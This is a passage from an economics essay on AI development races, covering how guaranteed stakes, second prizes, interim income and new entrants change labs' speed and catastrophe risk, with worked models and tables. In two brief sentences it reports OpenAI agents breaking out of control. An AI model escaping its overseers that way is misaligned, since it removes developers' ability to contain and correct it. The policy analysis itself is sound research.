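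Existing pledges are much smaller than the ones in these examples. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*. If every lab gave away 5 percent of its winnings, with $v = 0.6$ and $e = 0.5$, a leader that is 0.1 ahead would raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.206. The fund may do a lot of good, but it gives labs little reason to slow down.

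### The guaranteed stake in Gan's model

Gan separates the guaranteed stake from the prize for winning. Each of $N$ labs chooses what share of its computing power to put into building stronger models. A higher share brings its arrival date $T$ forward but raises the danger for everyone. Each lab's payoff is

$$U = e^{-H} \times e^{-rT} \times (\Pi p + B)$$

The factor $e^{-H}$ is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe, where $H$ is the industry's cumulative hazard over the whole period. The factor $e^{-rT}$ discounts later payoffs at a monthly rate $r$. In the bracket, $\Pi$ is the prize for commercial leadership, $p$ is the lab's chance of winning it, and $B$ is the lab's guaranteed stake. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize and every lab's stake.

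Whether a lab slows down depends on what it gains by arriving a month sooner. Suppose three labs compete for a prize of 300 and each has a stake of 100, the proportions in Gan's baseline. When the labs are level, each expects a third of the prize plus its own stake, or 200 in total. At Gan's contest sensitivity, $\kappa = 0.075$, a month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. That raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 5, or 2.5 percent of its expected payoff. Receiving the payoff a month earlier adds 0.25 percent through discounting, for a total gain of 2.75 percent.

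On the other side is the danger. Each lab accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so slowing down by itself brings it only a third of the reduction that it would enjoy if all three slowed. It accepts a month's delay only if a month's delay by everyone would cut cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Gan calls this threshold the racing hurdle. In general it is

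$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi, \qquad \pi = \frac{\Pi}{\Pi + NB}$$

where $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Labs that could make a binding agreement would accept a month's delay for a reduction of just 0.25 percent. Nobody gains a lead when all of them slow down together, and together they bear the whole hazard.

The hurdle depends on the size of the prize relative to the stakes, so raising the stakes has the same effect as shrinking the prize. Tripling each stake from 100 to 300 lowers $\pi$ from one half to one quarter:

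| Stake of each lab (prize of 300) | $\pi$ | Racing hurdle per month | Computing power for stronger models | Months to the end of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.25 | 4.5% | 8.4% | 29 | 49% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 33 | 0.75 | 12% | 95% | 15 | 81% |

With the larger stakes, a month's head start is still worth 5 to a lab, but the lab now expects to get 400, so the gain is only 1.25 percent. The hurdle falls by less than half, but the labs cut their research computing by five sixths. At the other end, a lab can put at most 95 percent into stronger models, because Gan reserves 5 percent for safety research. The race therefore can't get much faster, and the risk rises only to 81 percent.

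Getting this result with outside money is expensive, because raising the three labs' stakes by 200 each costs 600, twice the prize. The labs can get the same result without outside money by taking 150 out of the prize and giving 50 to each lab. The prize and each lab's stake are then 150, which also makes $\pi$ one quarter.

Having a stake that a catastrophe would destroy gives labs a reason to want less danger, but this slows them down only if a slower race is safer. In Gan's calibration, a slower race is safer because safety knowledge builds up with time. If safety research taught the labs nothing, a slower race would only mean more months with dangerous systems. Gan finds that the labs would then not slow down even under a common rule, and larger stakes would not help either.

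### How far the result extends

Guaranteed stakes lower the racing hurdle less when catastrophe is less likely. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, instead of 75 percent, and refits the contest so that labs still put half their computing power into research. The racing hurdle is then only about 1.7 percent a month. Nearly half of it comes from discounting and from each lab counting only a third of the danger, and a larger stake changes neither. By Gan's formula, tripling the stakes lowers this hurdle by about 28 percent, compared with 45 percent in the baseline.

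In the milder case, fully removing the reward for arriving first closes 69 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing labs and labs under a common rule, compared with 91 percent in the baseline. These are upper estimates because they assume that the contest is removed first, while each lab still disregards the danger to others. Averaged over both orders of removing the contest and the disregard, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap in the milder case and 65 percent in the baseline. By this average, a policy that deals only with prizes leaves more than half of the gap in place in the milder case.

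The prize share is an assumption. Gan sets $\pi$ at one half and then chooses $\kappa$ so that labs race at the intended speed. That speed determines only the product of $\pi$ and $\kappa$, so small prizes with a very decisive head start would produce the same speed as large prizes with a less decisive one. The difference matters when using the model to set the size of an intermediate prize, because the effect of an extra dollar of guaranteed stake depends on the size of the existing stakes.

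Gan states several other limits. Each lab picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so it can't speed up when a rival gets close. Safety effort is fixed, although Gan separately tests what happens when an outside rule raises it. Computing power grows at the same rate whatever the labs do, and safety learning does not speed up as total computing power grows. The number of labs also changes the hurdle, even when each lab's stake stays the same.

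The results above also assume that every lab gets the larger stake. If only one lab has a reason to slow down, most of the benefit disappears. When one lab in the baseline cuts its research share from 50 to 5 percent, the other two cut theirs only to 44 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 percent. If all three cut theirs to 5 percent, the probability would fall to 40 percent.

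Larger stakes can make rivals less inclined to follow a lab that slows down or pauses. When one lab slows down a little, its rivals' chances of winning rise. Their extra speed then has more influence on the result, which encourages them to go faster, but their expected payoff also rises, which makes them more careful. Gan shows that near an even race the rivals slow down if the prize is more than $N(N-2)$ times the stake, and speed up if it is less. With three labs the threshold is three, exactly the baseline ratio of prize to stake, so the rivals do not react to a small change. If the stakes triple, the ratio falls to one, and the rivals would respond to one lab's restraint by speeding up slightly, although all three labs would still be going far more slowly than before the stakes rose.

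Gan also analyses a race in which nobody can get ahead because every lab publishes all its findings about capabilities at once. The labs all work from the same frontier, and each has a one-in-three chance of the prize however hard it works. This in effect adds a third of the prize to each lab's guaranteed stake. Each lab's research also speeds up everyone's progress equally, so it no longer gains privately from creating a danger that mostly falls on others. The labs go as slowly as they would under a common rule, taking 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe is about 6 percent. If the labs keep their research separate but the prize is awarded by lottery, that probability is about 12 percent.

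Real publication falls well short of this. A lab that delays publication by a few months keeps a head start for that long, and research it keeps private still gives it an advantage. Published findings also help foreign rivals, an effect not included in the model.

### When profitable firms stop

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, instead ask when two competing firms would stop altogether. Both firms advance at the same steady pace until each decides to stop for good. Advancing brings a rising risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning money from what they have built.

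Suppose a firm's profits grow by 10 percent with each step forward, and a step carries a 6 percent chance of disaster. If its rival stays where it is, the firm should continue, because it raises all its future profits by 10 percent and loses them with a probability of only 6 percent. When the hazard exceeds the growth in profits, it should stop. Fudenberg and Koh's rule is to stop when

$$\text{proportional growth of profit} \le \text{hazard rate}$$

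where the growth is what the firm gains from its own progress while its rival stands still. If firms can see each other stop immediately, neither goes past the point where a firm level with its rival would stop under this rule. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and will stop too.

The rule depends on how fast profits grow, not on their size, so doubling profits at every level of technology changes nothing. Adding a fixed amount does matter, because the firm would lose it in a disaster but it doesn't grow when the firm advances. If a firm earns 100 from the market, growing by 10 percent with each step, and another 100 from a fixed annual payment, its total income grows by only 5 percent. With a 6 percent hazard, the firm should then stop, whereas without the fixed payment it should continue.

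This is an inference from Fudenberg and Koh's rule, since they do not analyse a fixed payment, but one of their examples gives a similar result. Two manufacturers competing in a larger market stop earlier because their profit margins are already high and further cost reductions add proportionally less.

Another of their examples can show how large the effect might be. Two firms compete for shares of a growing market. When they are level, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 80 percent per unit of progress, partly because the market grows and partly because it takes customers from its rival. The hazard starts at 20 percent per unit and rises by about half with each further unit. Here is where a firm that is level with its rival would stop, with and without a fixed payment:

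| Fixed payment to each firm | Progress before stopping | Probability of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 units | 78% |
| Equal to its starting profit | 2.5 units | 58% |
| Three times its starting profit | None | 0% |

These figures compare stopping with going on alone and are not a full solution for two firms. Fudenberg and Koh assume in their proof that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's proportional gain from advancing, and a large fixed payment can violate that assumption. The precise stopping points are uncertain, though the direction of the effect seems fairly secure.

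A stake gives a firm a reason to want the race to end, but the firm may still be unwilling to stop first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms facing high levels of danger want to stop only if their rival does too. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race forever, because a firm that stops falls behind while the danger continues. Similarly, if each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be irrational and never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. In one example, where news takes an average of two units of time to arrive, this happens if each firm believes the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9 percent. That threshold is very low, but the example also has a very high hazard, which makes stopping unusually attractive.

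The same two economists let firms pause and resume in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the level of capability that is safe rises steadily over time. A firm's profit grows at a rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and falls at a rate $\beta$ with its rival's. The safe level rises at a fraction $g$ of the firms' top speed. Two thresholds for the hazard separate the possible outcomes:

- below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, firms that are level at the edge of safety cannot keep to the safe pace for good;
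- between that and $(1-g)\alpha$, both racing and keeping to the safe pace are possible equilibria;
- above $(1-g)\alpha$, racing flat out at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, so at a hazard of 0.9 the firms might or might not race, depending on what each expects the other to do. If each firm also has a guaranteed income equal to its market profit, capability has half the proportional effect on its total income, and the thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A hazard of 0.9 then rules out racing. This too is an inference, and only approximate. If market profits grow while the guaranteed income does not, the guaranteed income matters less as the race goes on, so an amount large enough to prevent racing today may be too small in three years.

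Hidden progress weakens this restraint, because a firm that can develop models in secret before deploying them can build up a lead before its rival reacts. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that, at intermediate levels of danger, firms can keep to the safe pace only if the period of secrecy is short enough. A government that offered stakes to slow a race would therefore also want to know what the labs have built but not released.

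### Money that does not slow anyone down

All these results depend on the catastrophe destroying the money. If every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model had a bank balance that survived a disaster, the balance would add the same amount to every outcome, so it wouldn't affect the teams' choice of safety level. With $e = 1$ and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.1 however rich the teams were.

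Much of the money people make from AI may survive a catastrophe. When a company goes public, its founders and staff can usually sell some of their shares and put the proceeds elsewhere. If a disaster then led governments to ban advanced AI, the company would lose its value, but an employee who had already sold shares to buy a house would still own the house. Shares that the owner can't sell for many years are therefore more likely than cash to encourage caution.

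A catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy every payoff. But the people who run AI labs already have a guaranteed stake in avoiding one, because it would kill them and their families. If that has not made them cautious enough, a government contract probably would not either. They may think the risk is small, or that a rival would create it anyway, and having more money at stake would do little to change either belief. The argument for guaranteed stakes is therefore probably strongest for mid-sized disasters, which would ruin the AI industry but leave most other things intact.

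Smaller accidents can leave the labs' stakes intact. OpenAI lost some time and computing power when its agents broke out, but it and its rivals stayed in business. When an accident harms only outsiders, the labs' stakes give them no reason to prevent it, but liability for the damage would.

A lab also has less to lose in a catastrophe once it has spent its prize money. If it used a grant to pay last year's salaries, none of that money is left to lose. If it bought chips, a catastrophe could still make them worthless, but the lab can also use them to go faster.

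A stake also deters a lab less if the lab expects to lose it anyway. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, danger continues after the firms stop, because the systems they have built remain risky. A firm's decision to stop then depends on how much a further step would add to the danger, relative to the sum of the existing danger and the rate at which the firm discounts future profits. Suppose a further step adds 4 percentage points to the annual hazard and the discount rate is 10 percent. With an existing hazard of 10 percent, the firm stops if its profits grow by less than 4/20, or 20 percent, per step. With an existing hazard of 30 percent, it continues until growth falls below 4/40, or 10 percent. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as having "nothing left to lose". The result suggests that guaranteed stakes are more useful early in a race, before dangerous systems are in wide use.

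Finally, the payment has to grow more slowly with the lab's own capability than the rest of its income does. Under the stopping rule, the lab's decision depends on the average growth of all its income. Suppose a lab has market profits of 100 that grow by 8 percent with each step forward, and it faces a hazard of 6 percent. If a ministry pays it a flat retainer of 100, the average growth falls to 4 percent and the lab stops. If the ministry's payments also grow by 8 percent per step, the average stays at 8 percent and the lab continues as before. If the ministry pays by test score and its payments grow by 12 percent per step, the average rises to 10 percent. The lab then has more to lose in a catastrophe than it had without the contract, but it will accept a higher risk of one before it stops.

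## Income that pays for the race

An intermediate prize that a lab receives before the race ends may speed up the race, even if it also makes first place matter less. How much it speeds up the race depends on how labs use the money, and models of AI races make very different assumptions about that.

### Teams that spend all they can

Two economists who modelled a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task, found that a second prize leads teams to invest more. In their model, a team that invests $x$ wins with probability

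$$p = \frac{a\,x}{b + x + x_{\text{rival}}}$$

This is the simple contest with two additions. The number $a$ is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, however much it spends. The number $b$ represents the difficulty of the research, so a team can fail even without a rival.

The teams don't maximize profit. Each wants the best possible chance of winning, as long as it breaks even on average. With a first prize of 1 and a cost of $c$ per unit of investment, a team with no active rival breaks even when $ax/(b+x) = cx$, so it invests

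$$x = \frac{a}{c} - b$$

The team with the higher value of $a/c - b$ invests that amount. The other stays out, because any investment would lose money.

The second prize, worth $\alpha$, goes to a team that falls short of AGI but still builds something valuable. The chance of that has the same form as the chance of winning, with $d$ in place of $a$. Both teams could earn this prize, so it is closer to a threshold prize than to a rank prize. It has the same effect on a team's expected winnings as raising $a$ to $a + \alpha d$, and investment becomes

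$$x = \frac{a + \alpha d}{c} - b$$

With $a = 0.4$, $d = 0.5$, $b = 0.1$, $c = 1$ and no second prize, the team invests 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A second prize of $\alpha = 0.3$ adds 0.15 to $a$, which raises investment by half, to 0.45. The chance of reaching AGI rises much less, from 30 to 33 percent, because the team is already close to the limit of what its technology allows.

In the two-lab contest discussed earlier, a second prize slowed both labs because the loser received it automatically. Here, trying harder makes both prizes more likely. The model also assumes that teams put all their spare money into the race. These two assumptions can be separated by adding a team that maximizes profit, and by replacing the second prize with a flat grant of 0.12, which is about what the second prize pays the break-even team on average:

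| Investment | No second prize | Second prize of 0.3 | Flat grant of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that spends until it breaks even | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Team that maximizes profit | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The break-even team spends any money it gets, whatever its source. The profit-maximizing team keeps the grant and doesn't change its investment, but it invests a little more when there is a second prize to earn. So a flat payment speeds up only teams that care more about winning than about money, while a payment that grows with effort speeds up both kinds.

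This model has no variable for safety, so the algebra is the same whether the extra 0.15 pays for chips or for testing. The result is therefore about racing effort and leaves open whether teams cut more corners.

The economists' policy advice is also hard to reconcile with their result. They warn that a second prize makes public control of AI more urgent because it makes AGI more likely. But they also recommend that governments offer second prizes through public procurement, arguing that higher investment would leave fewer teams able to compete. In their basic model, only the strongest team invests even without a second prize, so higher investment can't reduce the number of competitors. Their advice makes more sense for contracts with safety requirements, which they also propose.

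They also suggest taxing the winner, which has the opposite effect to a second prize. In the example above, a 37.5 percent tax on the first prize would bring investment back down from 0.45 to 0.3. On average, the tax would raise exactly as much as the second prize costs. In this model, then, a second prize speeds up the race unless the winner pays for it.

### What labs do with extra money

AI labs currently look more like the break-even team than the profit-maximizing one. Anthropic's prospectus showed a loss of 42 billion dollars in 2025, as Dina (2026) reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Without an accounting charge of 34 billion, the loss was still about 8 billion. The company had also committed to 518 billion dollars of computing power, most of which it cannot cancel. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites the 2026 accounts of one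 frontier lab, which spent at least 73 percent of its computing budget on something other than serving paying customers. Some of that may have been safety research, so it is an upper limit on what the lab spent on racing.

A lab that loses money every year can keep spending beyond its income because investors cover the difference. A government contract worth a billion dollars might therefore replace a billion that investors would have supplied. Income probably matters more for how long a lab can stay in the race, because it makes investors more willing to keep funding the lab and helps cover commitments the lab can't get out of.

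Earning money from customers also requires chips. Gan notes that Anthropic said in its filing that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply. If a lab in that position wins more customers, it has to take chips from research or safety to serve them, at least until it can get more chips. So interim income from customers may slow a lab down at first and speed it up later. A cash grant doesn't cause this initial slowdown, because the lab needs no chips to earn it.

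### Speed and safety from the same budget

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that choose how to divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

They find that fragmentation, meaning the same industry resources spread over more firms, shifts spending from safety to speed. A much simpler example than theirs shows why. Suppose each of $n$ identical labs divides its budget between speed and safety. A lab's chance of coming first is its share of all spending on speed. Its AGI is safe with a probability equal to the fraction of its budget that it spends on safety, and only the winner of a safe race gets anything. In equilibrium, each lab spends this fraction on speed:

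$$\frac{n-1}{2n-1}$$

The fraction spent on speed is 33 percent with two labs, 40 percent with three and 44 percent with five, and the chance of a catastrophe equals that fraction. A lab with many rivals has a small chance of winning, so a little extra speed raises that chance by a larger proportion, while the resulting loss of safety does not depend on the number of rivals.

Gan's model of the racing hurdle gives a similar result, although each new lab brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. Gan finds that labs put 11 percent of their computing power into stronger models when there are two labs, 50 percent with three and 95 percent with four. These figures assume that the danger from each lab shrinks as others join. If that danger stays the same, each lab may race less as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated,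 up to five labs.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. Below it, firms spend enough on safety that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for them. Above it, the expected value is negative, but they race anyway. For example, a safe AGI might be worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, with a 30 percent chance, whoever wins, of a catastrophe that costs each firm 300. The expected value of winning is then 70 − 90 = −20, and that of losing is −90. Both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one firm expects the other to build it, winning leaves that firm 70 better off than losing. Such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

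Making the catastrophe worse for both firms doesn't narrow the gap between winning and losing. If each firm loses 600 instead of 300, winning is worth −110 and losing −180, so the gap is still 70. Tan (2025) similarly concludes in *The Suicide Region* that such a race stops only if developers have to bear the losses from ruin. In this example, the firm that causes the catastrophe would have to lose 233 more than its rival. A second prize of 40 for the loser of a safe race would narrow the gap from 70 to 42, provided the firms don't spend the money on going faster.

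Interim income would add to the firms' resources. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, AGI always arrives sooner when every firm has more resources. The extra resources lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives if the number of firms is below the critical market size, and raise it if the number is above.

A likely reason is that when AGI has a positive expected value, firms have something to protect, so they spend part of the extra money on safety. When its expected value is negative, richer rivals bring a bad outcome closer, so a firm has less to lose by hurrying, and the best it can hope for is to be first.

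Even with few firms, extra income can make AGI safer but still raise the chance of a catastrophe in the near term, because AGI is more likely to arrive soon. Suppose the income lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 18 percent if AGI arrives, but raises the chance that it arrives within ten years from 50 to 60 percent. The chance of a catastrophe within ten years then rises from 10 to 10.8 percent. Whether that is worse overall depends on what people would have done with the extra time if AGI had arrived later.

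Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and speed. An intermediate prize supports competitors without limiting their number, and it may attract new ones. In the model, governments could also spend their money on a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, which could encourage private firms to be more careful. A payment to the runner-up instead gives a private firm more money to spend as it chooses.

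### Income that depends on speed

The firms in that model choose their budgets once and earn nothing along the way. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a game in which labs earn income during the race, and experimenters have since had people play it. Two labs compete over $W$ rounds. In each round they share an income $b$ from the products they have so far, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish all the rounds also wins a large final prize $B$. A safe lab moves at speed 1 and pays a cost $c$ in each round, while an unsafe lab moves at speed $s$ and pays nothing.

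With $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and $s = 1.5$, two safe labs each get half the income and pay 1, which leaves 1. If only one lab is safe, the income divides 1.6 to 2.4 in favor of the faster lab, and the safe lab keeps 0.6 after paying for safety. Two unsafe labs get 2 each. So these are a lab's earnings in one round, leaving out the final prize:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
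| Lab is unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A lab gains 1.4 by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. It saves 1 on safety and takes 0.4 of income from its rival. In general the gain is

$$c + \frac{b\,(s-1)}{2\,(s+1)}$$

which is $1 + 0.1b$ with these numbers. If income rises from 4 to 40 per round, the gain from being unsafe rises from 1.4 to 5. If the labs shared the income equally regardless of speed, the gain would stay at 1 however large the income was. The trouble comes from customers who prefer the lab that is ahead.

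The real effect may be larger, because labs in this game can't spend their income on speed. An unsafe lab facing a safe one earns four times as much as its rival (2.4 against 0.6). Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles the pace. On that assumption, if both labs spent all their income on chips for research, the unsafe lab would soon be going twice as fast as its rival because of its income alone. It would then win still more customers. Outside investors could weaken this feedback by funding the lab that is behind.

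### Short and long races

The income matters more in longer races. Han and colleagues set the final prize at 10,000. In a race of 100 rounds, which they call the early regime, the final prize is worth 100 per round, far more than an income of 4. In a race of a million rounds, the late regime, it is worth only 0.01 per round, and almost all the money comes from products.

Unsafe labs also risk a setback that costs them everything they have earned. In the early regime, two unsafe labs finish in two thirds of the time two safe labs take, so they do better unless the risk of a setback is above 33 percent. But a single unsafe lab also beats a safe one to the whole final prize. When labs copy whichever strategy earns more, they end up safe only if the risk is above about 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, they end up unsafe even though they would be better off if they were all safe. With five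 labs instead of two, the 78 percent threshold rises to 94 percent.

In the late regime, safe labs do much better, and so do labs that start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Han and colleagues argue that governments should encourage risk-taking in some long races, because labs are more careful than is good for them. But they measure welfare by the labs' average earnings, which leaves out harm to anyone else. Their argument is therefore weak for any technology whose accidents mostly hurt outsiders.

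The basic game assumes that any lab is equally likely to compete with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates networks in which a few labs have many rivals and most have only a few. Unsafe play was much less common in these networks, in both short and long races. When every lab had the same number of rivals, arranging them in a grid made almost no difference. This suggests that a regulator could achieve a lot by influencing the few companies that have many rivals.

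### When unsafe labs can lose their income

So far, more income has made unsafe play more attractive, but this can change if customers find out about unsafe work and stop buying. In Han and colleagues' game, an unsafe lab that gets caught earns nothing in that round. If the chance of getting caught is $q$, an unsafe lab facing a safe rival earns $2.4(1-q)$ on average, compared with 1 if it is safe. Being safe therefore earns more if $q$ is above about 58 percent.

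If income is 40 per round, an unsafe lab that escapes detection earns 24 and a safe one earns 19, so a detection rate of 21 percent is enough. In general the required rate is the gain from being unsafe divided by the income that the lab would lose:

$$q = \frac{1 + 0.1b}{0.6b}$$

More income raises both the gain and the possible loss, but the loss grows faster because the cost of safety stays the same. But the required rate never falls below about 17 percent, because a larger income also makes extra speed more valuable.

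These figures are for a single round and a safe rival, ignoring setbacks and the final prize. If the rival is unsafe, the required detection rate is lower, at 43 percent for an income of 4 and 18 percent for an income of 40, because a safe lab can get the whole market if its rival is caught. At a detection rate of 50 percent and an income of 4, each lab does best by doing the opposite of the other, so one lab would tend to be safe and the other unsafe.

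Losing customers for longer would be a stronger deterrent. Han and colleagues consider a lab that loses its income for many rounds after being caught. In a long race, this has the same effect as being certain to be caught in every round. Inspectors with only a 1 percent chance of catching an unsafe lab in each round would still catch it after 100 rounds on average, and it could then lose its income for the rest of the race.

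But customers may not leave at all. OpenAI was still selling its newest model in September 2026, two months after it disclosed its agents' break-out. If a lab that gets caught loses only half its income for the round, the required detection rate doubles, to 42 percent for an income of 40. For an income of 4, even certain detection wouldn't be enough.

More labs also weaken the deterrent, because each gets a smaller share of the income. With five labs and a total income of 40, the detection rate needed to keep one lab safe when the other four are rises from 21 to 36 percent. With a total income of 4, each safe lab would get 0.8, which is less than the cost of safety.

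Setbacks work in a similar way to detection. The table gives the risk of a setback above which safe play pays better on average, for a lab whose rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. There is no detection, and the last column changes Han and colleagues' assumption so that a setback costs the lab only the final prize:

| Income per round | Long race | Short race | Short race, lab keeps its income |
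|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64% | 78% | 79% |
| 40 | 23% | 69% | 82% |
| 100 | 20% | 59% | 88% |

If a setback wipes out a lab's income, a larger income makes safe play the better choice at lower levels of risk. The income then works like the guaranteed stakes discussed earlier, even though the faster lab gets more of it. If the lab keeps its income after a setback, a larger income has the opposite effect, because it adds to the reward for speed without adding to what the lab could lose. In a long race, such a lab would have almost nothing to lose from a setback, so no level of risk would make it play safe.

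## Whether intermediate prizes draw in more developers

The contests discussed so far have a fixed number of labs. But a larger or more widely shared prize may attract another company, and the extra lab may matter more than the prize's effect on the labs already racing.

### When another lab can afford to enter

A company enters if it expects to win more than it will spend. It can choose its racing effort, but it must also pay a fixed cost $F$ just to compete, for example for a first large data center and a research team. With $n$ identical labs and two prizes, a lab covers its costs if

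$$\frac{V_1+V_2}{n} - x \ge F$$

where $x$ is each lab's effort from the raffle formula given earlier. Labs keep entering until one more would make every lab lose money.

Suppose the fixed cost is 8. With a single prize of 100 and three labs, each expects to win 33.3 and spends 22.2 on effort. That leaves 11.1, which covers the fixed cost. With four labs, each would have only 6.3 left, so the fourth stays out. A second prize changes this:

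| | Left after effort, three labs | Four labs | Five labs | Labs that enter | Effort of each | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for first place only | 11.1 | 6.3 | 4.0 | Three | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| Second prize of 30 added | 19.4 | 10.6 | 6.7 | Four | 21.9 | 87.5 |
| Split 70/30 | 16.1 | 8.8 | 5.5 | Four | 16.3 | 65 |

With the added prize, a fourth lab joins the race and each lab makes almost the same effort as before. Total effort rises by 31 percent, compared with 7.5 percent if the number of labs had stayed at three. With the split prize, each lab makes 27 percent less effort, but the fourth lab brings the total almost back to its original level.

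The effect of a second prize depends heavily on the fixed cost. At a fixed cost of 20, only two labs enter with or without a second prize, and the second prize slows both of them. Total effort falls from 50 to 35 if the second prize is added to the first and to 20 if the first prize is split to fund it. At a fixed cost of 12, only two labs enter for a single prize, but either kind of second prize brings in a third. Total effort rises from 50 to 71.7 with the added prize and to 51.7 with the split.

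Open entry also weakens the case for consolation prizes. As shown earlier, dividing an extra 30 equally among the losers slows three labs. But at a fixed cost of 8, it also attracts three more, because nobody has to compete for the money. The six labs then make an effort of 13.1 each, or 78.3 in total. A government could avoid this by paying only labs that were already in the race on some past date, but that would protect existing companies from competition. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that critics already fear government intervention to slow AI would have this effect.

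### Contests that are costly to enter

Economists often advise contest organizers to limit entry. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, modelled a tournament in which researchers look for the innovation that a sponsor would value most. In this model, free entry is not best for the sponsor, because each researcher does less as others join. Fullerton and McAfee (1999) studied how an entry fee affects who enters such a tournament and how good the winning entry is. Fu, Jiao and Lu (2015), in *Contests with endogenous entry*, found that an organizer who wants the most total effort should generally exclude some potential contestants.

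The example above suggests a reason, which is that four labs spend 32 on fixed costs, none of which funds racing. But somebody who wants less racing can't simply reverse the advice and let everyone in, because although each lab would slow down, there would be more labs, each with a system that might cause a disaster.

When entry is open, a second prize attracts more contestants but reduces each one's incentive to exert effort. Azmat and Möller compared these effects on total effort in *Competition amongst Contests*, using the same rule for awarding prizes as in the table above. In their model, two contests with equal budgets compete for the same pool of contestants. Splitting a contest's budget attracts more of them, but the loss of effort is larger than the gain, so an organizer who wants to maximize total effort gives the whole budget to the winner. In the example above, the 70/30 split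 also produces less total effort than a single prize at a fixed cost of 8, but it produces slightly more at a fixed cost of 12. The results can differ because Azmat and Möller's contestants can enter one of the contests for free, whereas a lab in the example faces a fixed cost and may stay out altogether.

*The optimal allocation of prizes in contests with costly entry* (Liu and Lu, 2019) adds entry costs to the private-ability contest described earlier. A single prize still draws out the most effort when effort costs are linear or concave, although Liu and Lu had expected entry costs to favor more generous lower prizes. When effort costs are convex, they found examples in which entry costs change the best division of the prize money.

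All of these results concern prizes with a fixed total. They are somewhat reassuring about split prizes, at least when costs are not convex, but not about added prizes, which bring new money into the race.

Luck also affects how labs respond to a new rival. In the raffle contest, each lab puts in less effort when a rival joins, but total effort rises. Ryvkin and Drugov (2019), in *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments*, show that either effect can be reversed. With the power-law luck described earlier, and costs that quadruple when effort doubles, adding a fourth lab reduces each lab's effort by 40 percent and total effort by 20 percent, because with more labs it is more likely that one is too far ahead to catch.

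Leading labs may react to new entrants differently from the rest. In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 2,775 contestants whom organizers had randomly assigned to 755 programming contests. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. If AI labs behave similarly, a new entrant could speed up the leader, which may be the lab whose speed matters most.

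Second prizes may also attract weaker companies than first prizes do. Azmat and Möller find that able contestants are more likely than weak ones to choose a contest that gives most of its money to the winner. But *The Ponds Dilemma*, a study of who enters which contest, finds that the appeal of more or larger prizes does not rise or fall steadily with ability.

### The price of frontier computing power

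A company needs a great many chips to have any real chance of building frontier AI. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites research from 2020 which found that rising training costs were moving frontier work from universities to technology companies. Those costs have grown enormously since then. Anthropic's commitments for computing power total 518 billion dollars.

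If a newcomer must risk a tenth of that, about 52 billion dollars, for a one-in-four chance of second place, the second prize would have to be worth more than 200 billion dollars to justify entry by itself. An ordinary government contract is far too small to do that, though it might persuade a company that already expects large revenue from customers to enter.

However, a company that fails can recover some of the cost by renting out its data centers or selling its chips. A company that already owns data centers for other purposes has a much lower fixed cost, so it is more likely to enter than a start-up. Coming near the frontier may also be much cheaper than reaching it first, because a follower knows which methods have worked. A prize for near-frontier systems could then attract companies that would never compete for first place.

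High costs also limit how many prizes are worth offering. *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014) finds that, with a fixed budget, the best contest pays equal prizes to the top few contestants and nothing to the rest. As the cost of taking part rises, the best number of prizes stays the same or falls. A budget of 100 can fund at most 12 prizes that each cover a cost of 8, but only 5 that each cover a cost of 20.

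### What an extra lab does to risk

In Gan's model, the number of labs makes a large difference:

| Number of labs | Racing hurdle per month | Computing power for stronger models | Months to the end of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 28 | 53% |
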